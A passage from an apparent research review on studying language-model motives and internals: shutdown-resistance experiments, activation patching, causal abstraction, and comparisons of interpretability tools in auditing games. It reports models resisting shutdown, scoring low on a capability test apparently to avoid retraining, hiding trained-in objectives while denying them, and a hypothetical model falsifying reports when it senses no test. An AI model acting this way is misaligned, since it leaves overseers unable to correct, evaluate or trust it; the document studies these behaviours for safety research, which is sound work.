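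A misunderstanding of what the user wanted could also explain some of the 24% in the knowledge test (the first row of the table). In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a similar test in which a score above 50% would prevent a model's deployment and lead to further training. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the instructions mentioned checking whether it could be deployed. After the researchers clarified the instructions in two different ways, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

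But the clarifications may have changed more than the model's understanding of the user. They made the document longer and either marked the section on consequences as meant for developers or moved it to a list of past changes. R1 may therefore have paid less attention to the threat. *Why did my model do that*, by the same researchers, calls changes to the prompt their best method for testing motives, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change altered.

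### The missing manipulation

DeepMind's results rule out a survival drive strong enough to make the three models it tested in one environment override a clear order in more than a tiny share of runs. Palisade's results show that confusion about priorities does not fully explain every model's resistance. A drive to finish the task fits both sets of results best. Neither set shows whether models also have a weaker preference for their own survival, because most versions of the experiment threatened the task and the model together.

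A better test would vary the threat to the task and the threat to the model separately in the math environment. The shutdown notice could say either that another model will finish the problems or that nobody will, and either that the operators will restart the shut-down model later or that they will delete it.

| | Another model will finish the problems | Nobody will finish the problems |
|---|---|---|
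| The operators will restart the model | Neither motive predicts resistance | Task completion predicts resistance |
| The operators will delete the model | Self-preservation predicts resistance | Both motives predict resistance |

The order to allow the shutdown should be the same in all four versions, and pilot runs should show that models sometimes disobey it. If models always obeyed, a weak drive would again have no visible effect. Confusion about conflicting instructions could still produce the same results as the task motive, since the conflict matters less if another model will finish the work. The researcher should therefore ask the model, in separate runs, which instruction takes priority and whether it believes the notice.

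Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design. When they replaced deletion with restrictions, cases where models cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of runs, while cases where they cited the task stayed at 12%. When they guaranteed that the work would continue without the model, cases citing the task roughly halved and cases citing the model's fate did not change. These results suggest two separate motives, but they rely on the models' stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. The researchers also never tested a version with neither threat, which would show how much of the resistance has some other cause.

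## Checking a hypothesis inside the network

Two hypotheses can predict the same answers but require different intermediate results. *Activation patching* tests for an intermediate result by copying a network's internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes.

### Patching the Dallas question

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a network may find Texas first or go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". A researcher can test which it does in four steps:

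1. Ask the Dallas question and confirm that the network answers Austin.
2. Ask the same question about Oakland, which is in California, and confirm that the network answers Sacramento. Save the internal activity at the point where the network should be representing the state.
3. Ask the Dallas question again, but replace the activity at that point with the saved activity. Let the rest of the network run normally.
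4. Compare the answer with the predictions. If the network looks up the capital of whatever state is represented there, it should now answer Sacramento. If it goes straight from Dallas to Austin, it should still answer Austin.

The network might also answer Sacramento because the saved activity already contained the final answer. The researcher can check this by changing the second question to ask for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, which is Los Angeles.

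| What the copied activity carries | Answer to the patched Dallas question |
|---|---|
| The state, California | Sacramento |
| The answer to the other question | Los Angeles |
| Nothing that affects this answer | Austin |

The activity might also represent Oakland itself, which would also lead to Sacramento. A source question that names California but no city would test this. As a control, activity copied from a question about Houston should leave the answer as Austin. If it doesn't, the copying itself is disrupting the network.

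In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used the state. But they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut contributed to the answer too.

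### Matching a whole algorithm

A single patch tests one step. *Causal abstraction* applies the same idea to a whole algorithm: every swap in the hypothesized algorithm must have a matching swap in the network, and the results must agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. The condition is:

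translation of the network's state after a swap = the algorithm's state after the matching swap

One example is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The hypothesized algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks gave the same result. Two units in the network calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two values are equal only when the first two inputs match, so together the units represent the first check.

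With the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher replaces the values of those two units with their values from a run on 0, 1, 1, 1, where the first pair does not match. The algorithm now has one "no" and one "yes", so it predicts 0, and the network's output must also translate to 0. The network and the algorithm must also agree for every other swap.

In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. They also need to find each variable, which a network may spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* learns which combination of neurons to swap. The network stays fixed while the search adjusts the combination until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026).

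### The Clock and the Pizza

Internal evidence is especially useful when two networks give identical answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Telling the time works the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. One transformer design used ordinary attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions), and the other held attention constant. Both reached perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two designs used different procedures.

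Both procedures place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbors are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

- **Clock:** Add the angles. The total is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.
- **Pizza:** Find the point midway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoints for 10 + 3 and 0 + 1 both lie on the line at 15°.

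The Pizza procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line, so it can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The formulas for how strongly each procedure favors a possible answer c show the difference:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighboring numbers. For the correct answer, the cosine containing c equals 1, so the Clock score is always 1, while the Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

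| Problem | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The trained networks made up for such weak spots by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Two measurements separated a typical network of each kind:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
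|---|---|---|
| *Distance irrelevance*: how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| *Gradient symmetricity*: how similarly the output responds to small changes in the internal representation of each number | 99.37% | 33.36% |

The second measurement works because the Pizza procedure starts by averaging the two numbers and so treats them alike, while the Clock procedure multiplies their coordinates, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

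Zhong and colleagues then removed all but one circle from each network. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for some differences between the numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

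Distance irrelevance is a behavioral measurement because it uses only the network's outputs. But it needs the score behind each answer, since the answers themselves are always correct. Response times were useful for the same reason in Sternberg's memory experiments, where people's answers were mostly correct. Gradient symmetricity is not behavioral, because it depends on how the output responds to changes in internal representations. Removing circles manipulates the network's internals and produces a behavioral result.

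### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged the conclusion that these were two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argued that the Clock and the Pizza are different ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in a similar but approximate way, and together the groups identify one answer.

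Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They examined the signals entering the first layer after attention, which should form a circle if the network has already added the angles and a disc if it has only averaged the points. Both designs produced a disc, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The researchers also reported that neither of the original measurements always separated the two designs.

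This is good evidence against a pure Clock, but the designs are not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues labeled the difference in gradient symmetricity between them very strong. They also found that a few neurons in the design with ordinary attention had a component that depends on the sum of the two numbers, as the Clock predicts. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that some networks mix the procedures. A shared procedure with variations fits these results better than two separate algorithms do. Whether the variations count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the hypothesis specifies.

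### How language models add

Studies of addition in language models have also produced several descriptions of how the models add. Nikankin and colleagues, who described the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", checked their account by switching off neurons. Accuracy fell more when they switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem than when they switched off other neurons. This shows that those neurons matter, but a neuron that responds to a range of answers could also be part of a more regular procedure.

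Anthropic's 2025 study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. The researchers checked the paths by suppressing features and observing the effect on the output. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

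Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark concluded that several language models add by a procedure like the Clock. These accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to every tenth number could implement a heuristic for the last digit, belong to Anthropic's last-digit path or represent a position on a circle. To choose between them, a researcher would have to find a change to the network for which the accounts predict different sums.

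### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal signal that switches a model between reasoning and recall. They collected questions that mainly require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that mainly require recall, such as the capital of the United States. For a large set of exam questions, GPT-4o judged which kind each one was. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

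direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

This direction separated the two groups of questions across subjects, languages and question formats in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along the direction correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. This shows that the model represents something related to the difference between the groups, but the groups also differ in other ways, such as how often their questions involve calculation.

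To test whether the direction affects behavior, Hong and colleagues moved the model's activity along it, toward reasoning for reasoning questions and toward recall for recall questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the exam's reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Most other gains were much smaller, and in two of 24 comparisons the score did not change. They chose which way to move the activity for each type of question and tuned the strength on separate validation questions, so the results show that the direction can improve answers, but not that the model normally uses it to switch between reasoning and recall.

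A test on school mathematics comes closer to separating the explanations. If a model has memorized some of the GSM8K problems, shifting its activity away from reasoning should reduce its accuracy less on those than on the altered versions in GSM-Symbolic. The shift was less harmful on GSM8K, and a small shift even slightly improved accuracy there. But the altered problems also tend to have larger numbers, and any disturbance may reduce accuracy more on harder problems. Shifting the activity by the same amount in a random direction would help separate these explanations.

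In another test, the researchers took 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's label. After they changed the position to match the label, accuracy rose from 0% to 21%. Because they had selected only questions the model got wrong, any change that altered its guesses could have raised the score.

### Memorized errors still involve calculation

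*Reason to Rote* tested whether a network stops calculating when it gives a memorized answer. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit addition and gave 5% of the training problems wrong answers. The network learned to add new numbers correctly and also memorized the wrong answers. If it skipped the calculation on the memorized problems, the correct sum should not be detectable in its internal activity.

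The researchers applied the network's own final step to its intermediate layers to see which first digit of the answer each layer would give. On problems with memorized errors, the second layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. The next layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized digit about 100%. The network appears to calculate much of the correct answer and then replace it with the memorized one.

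Finding the correct answer in a network's activity does not show that the memorized answer depends on it. The researchers tested this with a second task about invented people. To name the crush of Adam's mentor, a network has to identify the mentor as Drew and then recall Drew's crush. A network that has memorized a wrong answer to the whole question could give that answer without identifying Drew. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the network's activity, the probability of the memorized answer fell, and the probability of correct answers to new questions fell even more. They compared this with removing a random direction from the activity to check that the specific information mattered.

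These networks were small and had memorized errors, so large models may store correct answers differently. Still, given this result, an old answer in a behavioral test shows only that recall determined the output. The network may also have worked out much of the new answer.

### Many explanations can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual internal checks lead to a single explanation. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and searched for explanations that passed the checks perfectly. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR alone. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also used causal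 swaps to test two complete algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. XOR has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail, so explanations of language models may be more constrained. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

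A well-chosen swap of a neuron's activity between runs can sometimes tell two explanations apart. Suppose one algorithm computes XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another computes it as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". A researcher thinks a certain neuron represents "not both" if the network uses the first algorithm, or "only the second input is 1" if it uses the other. The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1, 1 and replaces that neuron's activity with its activity from another run.

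| Inputs in the other run | If the neuron means "not both" | If it means "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Output 1 | Output 1 |
| 1, 0 | Output 1 | Output 0 |

Only the second swap is a critical test. But if the explanations assign their steps to different neurons, there may be no such swap, and each explanation can pass its own tests.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that if the translation between network and algorithm can take any form, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that the activity in each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps. The translation can then recover the exact input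 from the activity, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and set the activity to produce the required output, so in effect it carries out the algorithm.

Such translations can also be learned in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The hypothesized algorithm uses the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the swaps worked perfectly even in untrained language models with random parameters. A perfect score therefore did not show that a model used the algorithm, or even that it could do the task.

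This is mimicry inside the network. An unrestricted translation can treat every input separately, so it has even more freedom than the parallel search that reproduced Sternberg's straight line.

### Narrowing down the explanations

One remedy is to limit the translation. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, the swaps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* similarly restricts its search to a small number of linear combinations. The restriction makes a match harder to achieve, but it assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and some evidence suggests they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more convincing but could not give a formal reason for preferring them.

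Another remedy is to test the translation on new cases. In the mango task, the flexible translation failed when the test used names that were absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which translations to allow. Testing on new cases does not solve the problem completely, because the flexible translations still worked on new sentences with familiar names.

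Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. They suggest stricter criteria for finding out which procedure the network uses, such as accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out and using several kinds of evidence. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

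*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which each variable in the algorithm has its own separate block of variables in the network. Even then, a researcher can describe the same network with a different set of variables and carry the match over to the new description. Passing the swap tests therefore does not show which description is right.

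For the Dallas question, a researcher could learn the translation from questions about 40 states and test it on the other ten. The researcher should then repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random parameters. That copy has never learned a state capital, so if the swaps work equally well there, the answers are coming from the translation.

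## Comparing behavioral tests with interpretability tools

A good explanation of a network's behavior should help someone predict what the network will do when the input changes. Researchers call this standard *counterfactual simulatability*. It applies equally to explanations based on prompts and on internal activity, so researchers can use it to compare the two kinds of evidence directly. The most thorough comparison so far uses CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues also used to test for privileged access.

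### How CHIVE works

CHIVE looks for odd behavior in a model's answers, mostly to prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and then investigates the cause in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single answer.
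3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior now appears. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them meant to rule out other causes.
4. **Verify.** A language model acting as a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

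Other edits ruled out rival explanations. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. With a comment explaining what the parameters do, the rate was lower but still 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, it was 57%.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into test questions. Each question pairs a prompt edit with the claim that the edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded changes in between. The gap reduces labeling errors from noise, because with 30 answers in each condition and rates near 50%, chance can shift the measured difference by about 25 points either way.

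### Three tools that did not help

A predictor model read a transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three interpretability tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A *natural language autoencoder* describes the activity in words. Its training pairs a model that writes the description with another that tries to reconstruct the activity from it.
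- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity into features, each with a short label.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
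| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers gave Opus more tool calls. The tools also did not help on the full set of 4,433 claims, before the researchers filtered out those with vague causes or unreliable edits.

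The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma's recommendation would change if the prompt specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the claim's probability from 50% to 25%.

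In another case, the same tool misled the predictor. Gemma had looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user never mentioned, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Because the tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had produced a celebrity's name on its own and that changing the default would have no effect.

The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims.

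Either the connection is missing from the activity these tools read, or it is present and their output omits it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, lean toward the first explanation for a related question, whether a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. They gave the autoencoder information from more layers and earlier positions, which improved most of its other scores but not its score on this question. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence for the second explanation in two other models. On a similar task, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

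CHIVE's result has three main limits. First, the tools could only read internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions because changing the network comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. Second, anyone with access to the model could answer every question by editing the prompt, so the researchers treat the test as a stand-in for harder questions that prompt edits can't answer. Third, the correct answers come from behavior, so a tool that accurately described a mechanism would get no credit unless the description helped predict the effect of an edit.

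### Models with planted traits

Interpretability tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and investigators try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the teams found the objective. The teams had several techniques available, so the result does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

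Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, measured how much each tool helped uncover a model's secret. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions and one knew the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from a transcript. On ordinary prompts, its guesses usually improved when it also saw a sparse autoencoder's output or the words that the trained model's middle layers favored. The same information from the original model, before the secret training, mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the secret.

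Behavioral methods worked even better. In *prefilling*, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and a similar method, in which the model writes the user's next message, revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Neither worked well for the secret word, but the interpretability tools also did poorly when the investigator asked for that word directly.

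In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. An investigator model questioned each version, then made ten guesses about its trait, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
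|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus prefilling, simulated user messages or raw text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three methods, with another model writing many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The five interpretability tools helped on only one of four kinds of model: those that had learned the trait from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, while raw text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by almost four points on average. Karvonen and colleagues say such tools gave "clear uplift" in earlier auditing games, which overstates these results.

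The comparison also depends on how much help the investigator had in using each method. The behavioral methods added nothing until another model wrote the prompts. The investigator could also fail to understand relevant features found with a sparse autoencoder. For a model that cheated on programming tests, these included features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

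### Why planted traits may be easier to find

A model trained to hide the word "gold" may represent gold internally during a conversation about something else. An investigator can find the secret by looking for concepts that do not belong in the conversation. Gemma's mistake with the random number function involves no such out-of-place concept, because its cause, the parameter names, is already in the prompt. The investigator has to find out which of the prompt's many ordinary details caused the mistake.

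The way researchers train a trait into a model can make the trait unrealistically easy to detect. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without adding unrelated conversations to the training data. They later reported that this made the interpretability tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of training. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a trait so that they can study it.) The team used seven methods to train small models to have harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed its habit about equally often.

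Activation oracles still found the habit far more easily in some versions than in others. Their average success rate was 41.1% on models trained directly, 16.3% on models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers built the habit into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a trait might arise naturally. Similar behavior in two models therefore does not guarantee that a tool will work equally well on both. The researchers tested only three habits, in models with about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

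Artificial training can also make a trait harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues studied. One tool, which reads off the words favored by a model's internal layers, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. A tool can therefore fail because training damaged the model, so researchers should check for damage before attributing the failure to the tool.

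### Proposing hypotheses or deciding between them

Some researchers defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses. On this view, a tool can be useful even when its output is unreliable, as long as someone tests the ideas it suggests. CHIVE, however, mainly measures whether the tools help to decide if a proposed cause is correct.

There are good reasons to run another test before accepting an autoencoder's description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the method warn that nothing in its training goal forces the descriptions to be faithful. Denamganaï proves that an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee an accurate description. Suppose the describing model always writes "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructing model learns to swap them back. The reconstruction will be just as accurate, but a person reading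 the description will be wrong about both animals.

Karvonen and colleagues question whether interpretability tools are needed to propose hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

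| Behavior | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a wrong calculator result without saying so | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model chose the rhyme in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
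| Keeps giving a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | It had memorized the wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

This is good evidence that a language model can often guess the cause of a known behavior unaided. But there were only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording could have contained clues. The guesses still needed testing, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that deciding between hypotheses is an important skill to improve.

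Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help with a different problem, finding a behavior that nobody has noticed. One AuditBench model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to regulation, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behavior in 8 of 16 runs. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but prefilling with generated prompts raised it to 15.

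### The best case for the tools

The best evidence that interpretability tools can improve predictions comes from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed details. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some learned no explanation. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

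| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

*Relevance patching* estimates how much each detail in the input affects the decision. When the models could explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they could not, relevance patching raised accuracy by about four to five points, and by about ten when the predictor saw only three decisions. The sparse autoencoder and most other tools made little difference.

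Zhong and colleagues also found that this happened because the scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether the hidden rule used a detail. Scores from most of the other tools they analyzed depended more on which detail it was, such as color or price, than on whether the rule used it.

This may explain part of CHIVE's result. The question in CHIVE is what would happen if the input changed, but its three tools describe the network's current state. Relevance patching comes closer because it estimates the effect of a change. Nobody has shown that it would help with CHIVE's natural behaviors, which have messier causes than a rule about ten labeled details.

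CHIVE's predictors were also very capable models, which leaves less for a tool to add. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify writers' native languages, their age groups, and the period when books were written. It usually did better with descriptions of its own internal activity than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text. Developers can use a stronger model to read a weak model's transcripts, but they may have no stronger model to do this for their best one.

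### Choosing a method

A prompt edit is enough when the suspected cause is in the prompt, the researcher can change it without changing much else, and the behavior occurs often enough to measure. CHIVE's investigations cost about $1 to $2 each in investigator-model fees. The researcher should also try edits that would change the behavior only if a rival explanation were true, as the investigator did when it removed the code around Gemma's function.

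Researchers need internal evidence when the rival mechanisms give the same answers to every available prompt. They also need it to repair a fault inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that finding a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards does not show which components failed.

Prompts alone may also not be enough when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Making the scenario more realistic may reduce this suspicion, but it also changes the scenario, and either change could affect behavior. Bazzani and Mossing describe how researchers looked for internal evidence during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, using autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

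*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the autoencoder's measure of test awareness moved in the expected direction when researchers compared tests with real use, made prompts more realistic, or adjusted the model's internal activity directly. These results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it changes how the model behaves.

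To find out, a researcher can use the internal finding to predict behavior that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a model sometimes falsifies a report, and a researcher suspects that it does so less often when an internal signal of test awareness is strong. The most useful new scenarios are those where the signal disagrees with how the scenario looks:

| New scenario | Prediction from the transcript | Prediction from the internal signal |
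|---|---|---|
| Looks real, but the signal is strong | Falsifies at the usual rate | Rarely falsifies |
| Looks like a test, but the signal is weak | Rarely falsifies | Falsifies at the usual rate |

The researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Measure the signal before the model starts its answer, so that the measurement does not already reflect what the model did.
2. Record both predictions for each scenario before collecting answers. A capable model that sees only the transcript should make the first prediction.
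3. Run each scenario enough times to measure the rate of falsification, and see which prediction was closer. As a control, repeat the second prediction using signals taken from other scenarios. If these work just as well, the real signal added nothing.
4. Weaken the signal inside the network without changing the prompt. If test awareness was holding the model back, it should falsify more reports.
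5. Make an equally large change in a random direction as a control.

To tell apart two mechanisms that give the same answer to every prompt, a researcher has to predict how each network will behave after a change to its internals, such as removing circles from the Clock and Pizza networks.
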